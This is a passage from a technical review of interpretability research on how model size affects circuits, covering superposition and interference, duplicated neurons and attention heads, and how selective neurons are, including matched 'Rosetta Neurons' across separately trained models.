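This evidence concerns interference between updates during training, not interference between features when the finished model runs. Less interference between updates should make a task's weights more stable, but it doesn't guarantee a cleaner circuit. Huang and colleagues also note that they did not test larger models or models trained for much longer.

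*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ten language models on ordinary text using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a long list of candidate features. The typical feature stayed active over longer stretches of text in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between that length and the number of parameters. This may be because larger models devote more of their features to long-range context, but the study did not test that. It used 16,384 features for every model, so it can show a change in the mix of features but not in their number.

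### Overlap between directions in wider models

Even if the number of features grows as fast as the width, each feature may be subject to less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, distinguish weak superposition, where a network represents only the most common features, with almost no overlap, from strong superposition, where it represents all features in overlapping directions. They could move a recovery network from one to the other by changing its weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights.

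Under weak superposition, the loss came from the missing features, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. Under strong superposition it came from overlaps, and it was roughly proportional to 1/D for a wide range of feature frequencies. The reason is geometric. Among N directions of length 1 in D dimensions, the largest overlap (the dot product, ignoring its sign) is at least

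√((N − D) / (D(N − 1)))

When N is much larger than D, this is close to 1/√D and hardly depends on N. For 50,000 features, the formula gives 0.0358 at a width of 768 and 0.0150 at a width of 4,096, compared with 0.0361 and 0.0156 for 1/√D.

Suppose a component reads one feature while 50 others are present at strength 1. Typical overlaps are 0.036 in a model of width 768 and 0.016 in one of width 4,096, so the squared overlaps add up to about 0.065 (50/768) and 0.012 (50/4,096). If positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, the typical error in the reading is the square root of the sum, which is 0.26 in the narrower model and 0.11 in the wider one. The wider model would need about 267 other features present at once to have as much interference as the narrower one has with 50.

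This is consistent with the table at the start of the section, in which capacity fell as features were added. Capacity depends on a feature's overlap with every other feature in the model, while interference on a given input comes only from the features that are present. Suppose the narrower model represents 100,000 features, with 50 others present at a time, and the wider one represents a million, with 100 others present. The wider model has more superposition, with 244 features per dimension instead of 130, but a feature's summed squared overlap with the others present falls from 0.065 to 0.024. So superposition can persist at every model size, and even increase, while the interference on a given feature shrinks.

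The features of a common task should benefit most from the extra dimensions. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the squared overlaps among common features fell roughly as 1/D as the network's width D increased. Rare features had larger overlaps, some of which hardly fell.

Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the last residual stream vector into logits. These models have far more tokens than dimensions (D), yet no token had a vector of length zero, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/D, although they did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

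This is fairly weak evidence about circuits. Randomly scattered vectors would also have squared overlaps of about 1/D, so the result mainly shows that token vectors do not bunch together as models get wider. Vocabulary size stays about the same within a model family, so the measurement can't show what happens when a larger model adds features. It also covers only the token vectors in a single matrix, not the features that circuits use in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' loss fell with width at nearly the rate their theory predicts, but Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind this connection is not yet established.

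Overlap between features can sometimes help a network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that each one strengthens the reading of the others. This was especially common in networks with very few dimensions. A larger model with less overlap may therefore have lost some useful overlap along with the noise.

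### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Superposition can also make a mechanism look more diffuse than it is. To trace a circuit, a researcher can measure how strongly a feature in one layer connects to a feature in a later one by multiplying the weights along the path between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when both layers are in superposition, many of these connections exist only because the features' directions overlap. They call these interference weights.

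The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a small example. Suppose a circuit only has to pass each feature on unchanged, which takes five connections of strength 1. Calculating the connections from the feature directions gives the five that the task needs, plus ten with a strength of 0.31 and ten with a strength of −0.81. In five dimensions, the features could all be at right angles to each other, so the 20 extra connections would disappear and the circuit would look much cleaner while doing the same task.

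Olah and colleagues trained a network of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained another from a different random start. The real connections were strong in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The real connections in these networks were also easy to recognise by their size. But in a network that had to combine features instead of just passing them on, many interference weights were as large as real ones, so discarding the small connections would not have separated the two.

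A more reliable test is to remove one connection at a time and see whether the loss rises. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, so testing each one is impractical for a large model. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions. They think interference weights may be a fundamental obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining its output one prompt at a time.

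*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used one of these toy networks, with 128 features and 16,384 connections, to test a method that learns to rank connections by importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked connections and setting the others to zero brought the loss below that of the complete network, so at least some of the interference weights were making the network worse. A circuit without these weights may describe the task well but fail to reproduce the model's exact behaviour, because the weights still affect its output.

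The number of noticeable interference weights could fall sharply as models get wider. If 100,000 feature directions are scattered at random in 768 dimensions, a given feature overlaps by more than 0.1 with about 550 others. In 4,096 dimensions, it would almost certainly have no overlaps that large, even among a million features. A researcher who ignored every connection weaker than 0.1 would see a much tidier mechanism in the wider model, even if both models computed the answer in the same way. However, real features are not scattered at random. Olah and colleagues also did not test how interference weights change with width, and they describe their findings as very preliminary.

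## How extra neurons and heads can duplicate a mechanism

A model with less interference can still use more components for a task. Training lowers the loss, which doesn't depend on how many components the model uses. Spare neurons and heads can therefore come to contribute to a task the model already does well, as long as they don't make its answers worse.

Extra neurons and heads that duplicate a mechanism can often lower a language model's loss slightly, because the loss never quite reaches zero. Suppose a model is choosing between two names and the logit difference is 3 in favour of the right one, which gives a loss of 0.049. Another head that adds 1 to the logit difference lowers the loss to 0.018, and a second such head lowers it to 0.007. Accuracy doesn't change, since the model already ranked the right name first, but training still favours using both heads.

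Weight decay doesn't necessarily discourage this duplication, because it usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which can be the same for one neuron as for several. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 multiplies any positive input by 4, and its squared weights add up to 8. Four neurons whose weights are all 1 together produce the same output, and their squared weights also add up to 8. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would be lower for the single neuron, at 4 rather than 8, but it isn't the usual choice for language models.

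### Averaging independent errors

Copies of a component help most when their errors differ. If n components estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², averaging their estimates reduces the error variance to σ²/n, so the typical error falls from σ to σ/√n. If one head has a typical error of 0.4, averaging four such heads with independent errors reduces it to 0.2, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.1.

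The benefit of averaging shrinks quickly if the copies' errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). At a correlation of 0.5, four copies remove only 37.5% of the variance, and no number of copies can remove more than half. Averaging also does not correct a mistake that all the copies share.

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found signs of averaging in networks that learned to square a number. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden neurons each. The best of these used a mirror-image pair, with opposite input weights and the same bias, which gives the same output for x and −x. A network with 10,000 neurons also contained mirror-image neurons. For networks with N = 10 to 50 neurons, the loss fell roughly as 1/N, as it would if wider networks averaged more of these pairs.

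Liu and Tegmark then estimated how well two half-width networks would do with their outputs averaged. A two-neuron network did much better than two one-neuron networks combined, so its neurons were doing something together that neither could do alone. But a network of 20 or 40 neurons did only about as well as two networks half its size. The errors of the neuron pairs were highly correlated, so a network has fewer independent copies than it has pairs. Liu and Tegmark have since added a note to the paper calling its theory "questionable", but they stand by the experiments.

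### How tasks divide a growing supply of neurons

In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when several tasks compete for neurons. They started with the same squaring task in a network of 1,000 neurons, and penalised both the absolute sizes and the squares of the weights so that unneeded neurons would become inactive. As they increased the task's importance relative to the penalties, more neurons became active and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

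Song and colleagues next trained the network to square two numbers at once, with one task counting three times as much as the other. As they raised the importance of both tasks, each gained neurons, but the ratio of their neuron counts stayed at about 2.35. No neuron served both tasks. They propose that this ratio would also hold in a wider network, so doubling the number of neurons would give each task twice as many.

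They show that this could be the best way to divide the neurons. Suppose the total loss is a/n₁ + b/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons for the two tasks and a and b reflect their importance. For any fixed total, the loss is lowest when n₁/n₂ = √(a/b). If a is 9 and b is 1, the best division of 40 neurons is 30 and 10, and the best division of 400 is 300 and 100. (For two equally hard tasks with importances of 3 and 1, the formula gives a ratio of 1.7, so it explains why the measured ratio was constant better than it explains its value.)

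If this is right, a fixed task that uses five neurons in a small model would use 50 in a model ten times as wide, even though five were enough. Under the 1/n rule, a task can always benefit from another neuron, whereas under the allocation rule for dimensions, an important feature gains nothing after it has a whole dimension to itself. Both rules could hold in the same model, with a feature keeping one clean direction in the residual stream while more and more neurons write to it as the model widens.

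However, Song and colleagues kept this network's width fixed at 1,000 neurons, and more neurons became active because the task counted for more. Their proposal also assumes that the total loss is the sum of the tasks' losses and that training finds the best division.

Averaging doesn't explain their result either. When they matched up the mirror-image neurons and compared the errors of different pairs, most of the correlations were close to 1 or −1. The error fell as 1/n even though the copies' errors weren't independent. A loss that falls in inverse proportion to width is therefore weak evidence of averaging, especially since Liu and colleagues got the same relationship from superposition, where widening the network reduces the overlap between features without any copies.

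Results on a more complex task suggest that copying begins only after a network has the parts it needs. Song and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 30 neurons to calculate the distance between two points. At first, added neurons seemed to bring new functions, and the error fell quickly. Later neurons mostly repeated functions the network already had, and the error fell more slowly, as 1/n.

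There is some evidence of averaging in language models, but it concerns depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted the losses of about 200 training runs and found that the part due to limited depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In the Pythia models, most middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts, which were smaller in deeper models, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. A toy network showed the same pattern when it had to imitate a deeper network whose layers were unrelated and so couldn't be copied step by step. Averaging fits these results, but the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms. They also took their language-model measurements on ordinary text as a whole, so the results don't show that the circuit for any particular easy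 task gains copies.

### Clones in wide image classifiers

In image classifiers, each copy can be a whole group of neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues trained wide networks, then kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero. Without retraining, a fairly small group could still classify almost all the training images correctly.

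| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed | Groups that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call a group of at least this size a clone. They could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from those of one clone, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. As they kept more neurons, the gap between the network's error on new images and its lower limit shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. The typical error of an average falls at the same rate as independent measurements are added. In groups smaller than a clone, the network's error fell faster with each added neuron because the neurons were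 still contributing new information.

The neurons within a clone need not resemble one another. What the clones have in common is the information they carry as groups.

Clones appeared only when the network was wide enough to classify every training image correctly and was trained with weight decay until it did. On CIFAR-10, one network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and random groups of 128 and 256 neurons reached it within the next 20 passes. The same network trained without weight decay did not form clones. Widening only the last layer did not help if the rest of the network was too narrow.

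Doimo and colleagues found no clones in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs. Their widest network had 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the standard number, but even a random half of them could not reconstruct the rest. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

Language models never predict their training text perfectly, so they resemble the ImageNet networks more than the others. They might still form clones for an easy task such as IOI, which they do almost without error. But in these experiments, clones appeared when a network had mastered its entire training set. The experiments did not test whether a network can form clones for one easy task while still learning harder ones.

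### Spare attention heads

Attention heads can also duplicate one another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer to label an image by finding a matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label. The second layer had eight heads, and several became strong induction heads. The full network was right 99.99% of the time. Accuracy could still reach about 98% with only the best head, or with only the other seven together.

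The researchers then trained the network again with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up training but were not needed for the final result. A larger model could keep such heads because nothing removes them once it has learned the task.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help language models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Removing them did about 30 times as much damage in a model with 14 million parameters as in one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so its other heads may do some of the same work, although the study did not test this explanation directly.

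Extra heads can also make a model worse. In the simplified attention layer analysed in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant heads add noise that remains after training unless the layer's attention normalisation suppresses it. Whether another copy helps therefore depends on the model's architecture as well as the task.

### Several usable cues

A model can also use several different methods for the same task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Nanda wrote a forum post about the paper under the same title, and one reply argued that such mechanisms are probably inherently messy, because a model could identify an answer by its place in the list, its label and the number of wrong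 answers before it. There is little reason for it to rely on only one of these cues if it can use them all.

Using several cues can make a model more accurate. If three cues are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. But in ordinary multiple-choice questions, an answer's place and label always agree, since the third answer is always C. Combining these two cues corrects no mistakes, but training on such questions doesn't penalize the model for using both.

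Another reader wondered whether the mechanism would become cleaner if training continued until the loss stopped falling. Research on grokking gives some reason to expect this, because in grokking a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule. The reply was that cleaning up might also require different data, such as questions with randomised labels, to make the model distinguish between the cues. Even with unlimited data, the model would have limited capacity and would probably still spread its representations over many components. Nanda guessed that circuits are "pretty messy at all scales", which would mean size isn't the main cause.

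Singh and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides. Early in training, heads in the first layer helped to produce the answer directly. By the end, this direct route was almost irrelevant, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But several induction heads still did the same job.

Longer training can also turn neurons into exact duplicates. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how neurons in a layer tend to form groups with similar outputs. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a network with 200 neurons learned to fit four data points. Its loss was lowest after 447 passes through the data, but the neurons in two groups were still moving towards shared directions after about 16,000. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction act as one, so the network became simpler to describe even though these groups kept the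 same number of neurons.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested language models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" by asking who loves pie. To answer, the models combined the position of the relevant clause, the word "pie" that goes with the name, and a direct pointer to "Ann". In lists of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20% of a model's behaviour in the middle. This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't confined to the largest.

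### What copies do to the measured size of a circuit

Suppose a small model has five heads that do the same job and a large model has 20. In each model, the heads contribute equally to a total logit difference of 4, and their contributions add up. A circuit that keeps 80% of the logit difference then needs 80% of these heads, which is four in the small model and 16 in the large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
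|---|---|---|
| Heads that share the job | 5 | 20 |
| Heads needed for 80% of the logit difference | 4 | 16 |
| Logit difference lost by removing one head | 0.8 (20%) | 0.2 (5%) |
| Edges from an earlier group of the same size | 25 | 400 |

Both models use the same algorithm, but the large model's circuit has four times as many heads and is much less concentrated. It also has 16 times as many edges if every head reads from every head in the earlier group. Singh and colleagues found similar wiring in their small transformer, where several earlier heads fed several induction heads.

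The measured size of a circuit depends on the performance metric. If accuracy only requires a logit difference above zero, a single head is enough for full accuracy in either model, and both circuits have a size of one. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the best head reached 98% accuracy, so this metric would have suggested a highly concentrated circuit even though several other heads could do the same job.

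An automated search could make the large model's circuit look smaller than it is. If the search drops any head whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than 0.3, it keeps all five heads in the small model. In the large model, removing a head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so a search that tests one head at a time could drop all 20.

### When duplicates can be grouped

A larger circuit can still be simple to describe if its components fall into a few groups. If 20 heads all copy the same name to the output, one description covers all of them. The account of IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, groups 26 heads into seven types. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that layers may form similar groups, and that deeper models have more layers in each group without needing more groups.

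Removing random members of a group is one way to check whether they are duplicates. If they contribute equally and independently, removing a quarter of them should remove a quarter of their total effect. This test fails if other heads compensate for the missing ones, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), some induction heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia became much weaker while others became stronger. The heads of a 14-million-parameter model mostly changed in the same direction and by much less. Describing the larger model's heads would also require describing how they affect one another.

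Heads that use different cues can look like duplicates on ordinary prompts. A head that attends to the third answer and a head that attends to the label C behave identically until the labels are shuffled. Grouping them would describe the usual questions correctly but lead to wrong predictions for the shuffled ones. In Chinchilla, an explanation based on an answer's place in the list only partly worked when the labels were random.

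Grouping also becomes difficult when one head does two jobs. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raise the scores of words related to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raise the scores of countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Both types raise the score of "Italy", so it scores highest. These heads form two clear groups, but a third type does both jobs and fits neither group. Chughtai and colleagues separated its two contributions by tracing each to the words the head attended to, so the useful unit was part of a head.

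Using smaller units would not help with the clones in image classifiers, because the individual neurons have no fixed roles to sort them by. One random set of 100 neurons works about as well as another, so a researcher who searched twice could find two circuits with few neurons in common. On CIFAR-10, Doimo and colleagues estimated that the activations of the layer's 512 neurons varied in only about 12 independent ways, so a short description would have to refer to those patterns of activity instead of to particular neurons.

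## Whether individual neurons become more selective with model size

Larger models have more neurons, which should let more features have a neuron to themselves, but they also represent more features, which should keep most neurons shared. Between 2023 and 2025, studies of trained networks reached conflicting conclusions, partly because some examined the best neuron for a known feature while others picked neurons at random. A 2026 study of neurons that recur in separately trained models suggests that selectivity changes in opposite directions for these two groups as models grow.

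### How many neurons a feature needs

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. For each of more than 100 features, they lowered k from 256 to 1 and measured the probe's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it detects).

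On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the trend varied a lot between features. Larger models used fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupations, and some of these features had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. Parts of speech and compound words took about the same number of neurons at every size. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons, perhaps because larger models split a general feature, such as capital letters, into several specific ones.

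Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn parts of speech and compound words, but only models with enough capacity give facts their own neurons. If so, much of the average improvement comes from features that small models represent poorly. The features behind a fixed task are probably more like parts of speech, which hardly changed with model size.

Even when a single neuron is enough to detect a feature, that neuron may also respond to other features. The researchers probed for compound words such as "social security" and found many individual neurons that could distinguish the compound from its two words used separately. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model can still detect a compound reliably by combining several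 such neurons. Three neurons all responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different phrases, so their sum separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

The best candidates for monosemantic neurons responded to the context of a whole passage. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. Even these neurons are hard to confirm as monosemantic, because they might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

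### Disabling a French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues also set individual neurons to zero. Zeroing a single neuron that responded to French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on three Pythia models and found the same pattern. The paper took this as a hint that monosemantic neurons decline as models grow, and proposed that the decline helps larger models perform better.

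But their own results fit redundancy at least as well. In all three models, disabling the neuron increased the loss mainly on French text and had little effect on other languages. A neuron that had become polysemantic should have affected other text too. The smaller effect on French could mean that more neurons do the same thing. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest (524,288 against 12,288), and the increase in loss was 40 times smaller. This is roughly the expected result if the same fraction of neurons in both models is used for French and each of those neurons contributes equally. The close match may be a coincidence, since it comes from only two models.

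Disabling all the neurons that respond strongly to French would help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons are selective copies, the model should get much worse at French but not at other languages. If they are polysemantic, it should get worse at other languages too. Sparse probes are not ideal for finding all of these neurons, because a probe that already uses one French neuron gains little from adding a second. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons a probe has found and then probing again.

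Wang, Di and colleagues also developed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons, which serve only one feature, and reported that it worked well on language, image and physics tasks. However, the method also aims to stop the network from relying on only one neuron for a feature. This creates redundancy, which could itself improve performance, so the results do not show that polysemanticity was responsible.

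*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), a newer study of four models with 400,000 to 57 million parameters, found neurons that did seem to change function with model size. Disabling neurons associated with the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones, and neurons for different roles began to interfere with each other. Neurons associated with time stayed important at every size. All four models are very small, so the larger ones may have been learning to handle roles better as well as gaining capacity.

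### Neurons picked at random

In a follow-up, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, measured selectivity more directly. They picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and recorded their activations on text with known labels, such as its language. They gave each activation z the score

(z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation and S² is its variance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on French and 0 on eight other equally common languages. Its average score is 8 on French and 1/8 on each of the others. A neuron that reacts in the same way to all nine languages scores about 1 on each.

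For each neuron, the researchers took the label with the highest average score and compared that label's scores with the scores for all inputs. The difference was smaller in larger models, whether the labels were human languages, programming languages or sources of text.

This is evidence that the typical neuron becomes less selective for these labels. But a neuron that responds only to dates, in any language, would also score about 1 on every language and look completely unselective. If larger models devote more neurons to features these labels don't cover, the models' scores will fall even if those neurons are highly selective.

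Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had already disputed the claim of a steady decline, concluding that monosemanticity had no clear relationship with model size. They used an indirect measure from Gurnee and colleagues, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weight vector. For an idealised neuron distinguishing mutually exclusive features, this product is about −0.4 with five features and −4.2 with ten, so a more negative value suggests that a neuron is less monosemantic. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion version was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the still larger GPT-Neo was less so than all three. Yan and colleagues warned that differences in training can make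 such comparisons unreliable.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons, then scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to simulate the neuron's activity. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the scores fell sharply as the explained model grew. Less selective neurons would produce this result, but so would neurons that each respond to a single feature that is hard to put into words.

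Vision models showed no sign of improvement with size either. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the idea that larger networks can give more features a unit of their own. They chose 84 random units from each of nine networks, with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were natural images, the workers scored about 80% on every network, compared with 50% for guessing.

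Of the nine networks Zimmermann and colleagues tested, none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs did slightly worse. They found no difference of practical importance between any of the networks, including ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, the pair that comes closest to testing added capacity alone. However, the main test used only the images that activated a unit most and least. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cars could score well, so the test could miss an improvement in how units respond to ordinary images. Scores dropped steeply when the researchers used less extreme images.

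### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, divided neurons into matched and unmatched groups before measuring their selectivity. They ran the same 10 million tokens of text through two separately trained models and calculated the correlation between every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The researchers call the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons.

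A neuron dominated by one common feature should have a counterpart in another model trained on similar data, but a neuron that mixes many minor features probably won't, because each model can mix them differently.

Dravid and colleagues compared models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, at sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by 60%. The exponents for vision models with up to 5 billion parameters were in the same range.

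The best-controlled comparison used pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training data but different random seeds:

| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta Neurons | Share of neurons | Matches before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
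| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The untrained models had few matches and no steady trend, so the growth does not come simply from having more neurons to choose from. Another control used trained models but shuffled the text positions in one of them, so that its activations no longer lined up with the other model's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Longer training barely increased the number of matches in the 410-million-parameter models, from 5,154 after 52 billion tokens to 5,178 after 300 billion. The pattern did not hold for DINOv3, a family of vision models, which had no steady trend, perhaps because its training includes extra constraints on intermediate representations.

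### How selective the matched neurons are

To measure selectivity in language models, Dravid and colleagues compared the direction in which each neuron writes to the residual stream with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary. A neuron that promotes only a few tokens has a few very high similarities and many near zero, which gives a high excess kurtosis (a normal distribution scores 0). Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. It stayed low for the other neurons, and was close to zero in Pythia.

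This measure would miss a neuron that responds to one feature but affects many tokens. A second measure avoided this by using the kurtosis of each neuron's input, which is high if the neuron is usually quiet and occasionally responds strongly. The second measure showed the same pattern in Pythia and in OpenCLIP, a family of vision models.

For vision models, the researchers also showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As the vision models grew, GPT-5.4 judged more of the Rosetta Neurons and fewer of the other neurons to be monosemantic. To check these judgements, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

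A selection effect could explain part of the rise in selectivity among Rosetta Neurons. Matching probably favours selective neurons, and the matched share shrinks as models grow. The matched group's average could therefore rise even if no neuron became more selective, just as the tallest 5% of a population are taller on average than the tallest 17%. But selection alone would also raise the unmatched group's average, because more of the selective neurons would fall into that group. In the vision models, the unmatched group became less selective instead. Tracking the neurons for the same features across model sizes would be a stronger test.

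Dravid and colleagues tested a matched neuron, or Rosetta Neuron, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia that responded to JavaScript in ordinary training text. They used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, the same as they got by prompting the whole model to name the language of each function. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. It responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP code. This comparison involves one neuron of each kind in one model, so it does not test the effect of size.

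Disabling 2,672 Rosetta Neurons in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, about 7% of its neurons, damaged the model's predictions much more than disabling the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

In larger models, the text that most activated Rosetta Neurons was more often code and mathematics and less often general prose or conversation. Many of the added matches therefore seem to serve specialised subjects rather than the simple tasks that small models already do well. For a fixed task, it matters more whether the neurons for its existing features get cleaner.

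### A limited budget for isolation

Dravid and colleagues address this with a mathematical model that resembles the capacity allocation rule but divides up neurons instead of dimensions. It ranks features by importance, and the feature of rank r has importance

w(r) = C·r^(−β)

where C is a constant and β is greater than 1. If β is 1.5, the tenth feature is about 1/32 as important as the first.

In the model, each feature then has an isolation score, s, which is the variance the feature causes in its clearest neuron divided by the variance in that neuron from everything else, including noise. A feature with a score of 1 accounts for half of the neuron's variance, and one with a score of 9 accounts for 90%.

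The value of isolating a feature is w(r)·log(1 + s), so further isolation always helps but has diminishing returns. The total isolation of all features can't exceed κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. As with capacity, the best division makes a little more isolation worth the same for every feature that has any:

w(r) / (1 + s(r)) = λ

Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. There, λ equals w(r₀), and putting this into the equation gives

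1 + s(r) = w(r) / w(r₀) = (r₀/r)^β

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

Features ranked below r₀ get no isolation. Adding up the isolation of all the others and setting the total equal to the budget gives

κN = (r₀^β − β·r₀) / (β − 1) + 1

When r₀ is large, the first term dominates, so r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β). Since β is greater than 1, the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

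If β = 1.5 and κ = 1, keeping only the largest term gives N ≈ 2·r₀^1.5. The cut-off r₀ is then about 100 for a network with 2,000 neurons and about 400 for one with 16,000.

| Rank of feature | Isolation with 2,000 neurons | Isolation with 16,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 252 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 100 | 0 | 7 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

If a neuron needs an isolation of about 1.8 to match one in another model, 50 features qualify in the smaller network and 200 in the larger. The number of matched neurons quadruples, but their share falls by half, from 2.5% to 1.25%. (With the full formula, an eightfold increase in neurons moves the cut-off from 100 to about 379, and the tenth feature's isolation rises to about 232.)

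Isolation affects matching because it determines how strongly two neurons for the same feature correlate. If the feature has isolation s in both models and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the correlation is s/(1 + s), which gives 0.65 at an isolation of 1.8 and 0.97 at an isolation of 31.

The model's assumption that features outnumber neurons at every size already allows for the new features that a larger network learns. Important features still become cleaner because the new ones are less important and get little or no capacity.

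The predicted exponent is 1/β, so the measured range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Because β is an assumption of the model, agreement with the exponent is weak evidence for the model. The prediction that the two groups of neurons diverge is a better test. Dravid and colleagues simulated networks with the predicted levels of isolation and recovered the expected growth in matches. The simulations confirm that their matching method could detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it.

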